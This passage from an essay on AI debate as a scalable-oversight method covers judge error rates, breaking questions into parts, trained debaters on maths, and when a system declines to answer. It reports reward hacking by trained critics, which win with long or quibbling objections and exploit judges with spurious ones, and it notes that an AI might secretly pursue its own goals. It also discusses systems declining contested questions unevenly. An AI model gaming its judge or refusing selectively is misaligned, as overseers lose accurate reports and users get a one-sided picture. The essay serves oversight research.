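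This predictability also helps developers. Irving's method deals with errors in unknown places, and he hoped developers could handle known ones by other means. Buhl and colleagues mention letting debaters block types of claim on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. A debater might block appeals to an applicant's race, for example, and the judge would lose nothing of value. But a debate about sentencing could hardly proceed if every claim about the effects of prison were blocked.

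### Can anyone check the error rate?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked Irving how an experiment could verify ε when many of the relevant questions have no ground truth. A developer could set ε at 1% because that seemed reasonable, but could not find out whether people were actually wrong 5% of the time.

He also doubted that many useful arguments would survive. His example was asking whether a computer program will ever stop running, when a reliable but fallible source can answer such questions. The answers that bear on any one program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could reject all of them. Alice would then lose unless she could answer the question without the source.

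The same difficulty arises for contested subjects. If there are a million equally common questions, a limit of 1% lets Bob mark 10,000 of them, which might include every question about prisons. In that case Alice can't win with any claim about prisons, whether it's a false one that exploits people's feelings about burglars or a true one about reoffending. This would be a safe failure if developers took her defeat to mean "unproven", but if they took it to mean "false", the system would learn to deny true claims about prisons.

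One of Irving's two replies was that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a larger, more expert team with more time. Developers could compare ordinary judges with such a team on a sample of questions, provided they knew which distribution to sample from, which Irving acknowledged is hard. If they found no errors in 300 randomly chosen questions, they could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

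But the comparison measures how often ordinary judges differ from the team, and the team can be wrong too. Suppose ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions, 2% because they are rushed and 3% because of a moral prejudice that the team shares. The comparison will put their error rate at 2%. More time might not help either, as Recchia and colleagues found when people researched an AI system's answers online.

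Adding more people with the same leanings may help just as little. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate after discussion than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with different models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't help panels where every judge was a copy of the same model (50.9% before and 48.1% after). The result concerns AI judges, and the researchers can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference. Still, an expert team for checking ε should include people from opposing camps who first answer separately.

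Irving's other reply was to set ε as high as useful work allows. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this was not a great option, though he thought developers would have to set a number of safety measures this way. Nobody would know whether the resulting protection was enough. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the system becomes useless above 2%, developers will set ε at roughly 2%, and most of the errors will not be covered. On a contested subject, the system might become useless at an even lower setting, because Bob needs to mark only the few questions that matter.

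How low ε must be also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Buhl and colleagues rely on a setting where a few errors can cause only limited damage, such as an AI researcher confined to an offline data centre that the developer regularly resets. A 1% error rate might be acceptable there, but in criminal sentencing it could mean one unjust sentence for every hundred defendants.

### Parts on which experts still disagree

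Debate is supposed to make hard questions manageable by breaking them into parts. A judge who can't decide whether a sentencing law reduced reoffending may be able to check how many former prisoners were convicted again. But somebody must also decide whether the comparison group was suitable and how much a study from another country should count. Two criminologists with the same information might disagree about both.

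*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving wrote with three colleagues at AISI, argues that this problem affects most existing methods of scalable oversight, which assume that a single person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly. The paper's example is the question of whether a future AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. To answer this, someone has to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and experts may disagree about that even if they accept all the experiment's findings. A mistake about its relevance could undermine the whole safety assessment. Breaking up the task can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often that is true.

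Splitting a political question into parts could plausibly reduce bias in some cases, because the parts may be less charged than the whole. Few people will reject a percentage they can calculate themselves. But the bias may reappear when judges decide whether the percentage matters. A supporter of long prison sentences could accept every figure in a study that challenges their view, then dismiss the study because it was done in Norway.

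Combining the parts is also difficult because one mistaken assumption can affect several of them. Suppose three studies each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by 27. If all three rely on the same doubtful comparison group, they may provide little more evidence than one study, and the odds should rise only about threefold. A judge who likes the conclusion has a motive to overlook this dependence. According to the paper, existing methods do not handle this kind of shared uncertainty satisfactorily.

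Experimenters could investigate the problem even without a complete answer key. They could ask judges from both camps about the overall claim and each part of the argument, then compare how far the camps disagree on each. Suppose the camps differ by 30 points on the overall claim, by 2 on the calculations and by 28 on whether the Norwegian study is relevant. By breaking up the question, the experimenters would have found the source of the dispute, but they wouldn't have resolved it. They could then focus on finding evidence about relevance, such as whether earlier Norwegian results had held up elsewhere.

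### Trained debaters have mostly argued about mathematics

Stronger evidence about questions nobody can mark would come from debaters trained to win on contested subjects. Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters, but on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution and another criticised it. A smaller Gemini model judged the exchange, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

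At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right after debate training, compared with 72.6% when it was rewarded for convincing the judge without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as debate training continued, whereas without a critic it fell even as the judge's approval kept rising. On a question with no answer key, developers would see only the approval and could not tell when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate would be especially valuable.

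But the critic was not a reliable source of truth. In early trials, it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which persuaded the judge, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Even when they instructed it to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble over the wording of problems, because its reward depended on the solver losing. Quibbles might work much better in politics, where a debater can challenge what counts as "crime" or "harm". Kenton and colleagues caution that debate may behave differently on value judgements, where it could be harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

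They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), again on mathematics. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic helps an AI judge label answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles as correct or incorrect. Developers could use these labels for training, though Ethan Elasky and colleagues did not train any debaters. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own when a critic was present. One of these judges based between 67% and 82% of its correct verdicts on its own checking without a critic,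 but only between 16% and 31% with one.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before relying on debate, developers test whether judges check the critic's claims and whether the critic is better at recognising wrong answers. On a contested subject, developers could observe whether judges check the claims, but they can't establish that the critic is better at recognising wrong answers without knowing which answers are wrong.

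None of these experiments tested trained debaters on contested subjects, and Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study did not train its debaters to exploit judges' views. An experiment could combine the two approaches by training debaters to persuade simulated judges from both camps on claims with a trustworthy answer key, then testing them on real people and new subjects. Comparing the congruence gap before and after training would show whether the debaters had learned to exploit judges' views. Researchers would also need to check that the debaters had not learned tricks that work only on simulated judges.

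### Comparing methods instead of certifying them

Irving and Askell considered more modest ways to use judges whose accuracy is uncertain, such as claiming only that one method works better than another. An experimenter might not know how often people judge a contested subject correctly, but could still have evidence that they do so more often after debate than after consultancy.

Such a comparison can survive some errors in the answer key. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, and judges are no more or less accurate on those questions than on the others, then

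measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a 10-point advantage would appear as 8 points. The better method would still score higher on average unless at least half of the labels were wrong. This assumes that errors in the labels are unrelated to the judges' errors, which is a strong assumption because judges may share the mistakes of the people who assigned the labels.

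A comparison may also not hold under other conditions. In the COVID-19 study, for example, debate's advantage over consultancy depended on how often the consultants were truthful. Debate may also have a real advantage and still be too inaccurate to rely on. If it raises accuracy on a charged subject from 35% to 45%, developers should prefer it to consultancy but should not train a system on either method's verdicts.

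### Declining to answer

Another option is for the AI system to decline questions that people judge badly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, acting on every human verdict would have led to about 39 mistakes per 100 questions. Acting only on highly confident verdicts would have cut that to about 7, but left 72 questions unanswered. The paper's questions were about unfamiliar science, but on a moral question, somebody may be very confident because of a bias.

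The debate method that Buhl and colleagues discuss also leaves a question unanswered when slightly different probabilities for the parts of an argument would change the conclusion. This makes the method safer, but it would be of little use if many important questions were that sensitive.

Developers also have to find out which questions people judge badly. They can estimate this where they have an answer key, but elsewhere they may have to rely on warning signs such as disagreement between camps. Relying on disagreement would miss a prejudice that both camps share, and it could exclude a question that one camp answers correctly. If the system declined every question on which people disagree, a determined group could also stop it from answering questions about an established fact by disputing that fact.

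A system can apply a fair-sounding rule unevenly. For example, it might answer questions about the benefits of long prison sentences but decline equally uncertain questions about their harms. Readers would then get a one-sided picture even if every answer were correct. Experimenters could look for this by writing matched questions that suit opposite camps and comparing how often the system declines each. They would need to match the strength of the evidence as well as the wording, since a difference in evidence is a good reason to answer one question and decline another.

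### Waiting can take a side

Where people might still disagree in reflective equilibrium, Irving and Askell were willing to let an AI system refrain from acting while people deliberated further. This makes sense when a decision can wait and both sides can accept the current arrangement. If the judges for a system advising on a new sentencing policy disagree about what burglars deserve, the system can set out the options and leave the decision to a legislature.

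But many disputes are about whether to continue the existing arrangement. If a prisoner asks for early release and the system recommends further deliberation, the prisoner stays in jail. Someone who thinks the sentence is unjust won't see this as neutral. In a dispute over an abortion, a long enough delay can settle it by making the procedure unlawful or impossible. Declining to comment can have similar effects. A system that refuses to say whether a vaccine works, because the subject is controversial, may leave some people less willing to take it.

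When the judges can't be trusted, developers could ask members of both camps beforehand what they would regard as a fair response. For an abortion question, both might accept an accurate account of the law and the medical facts, even if they disagreed about everything else. If they can't agree, somebody has to choose a response. A court or legislature may have the authority to do that, but experiments on judges' accuracy don't give developers that authority.
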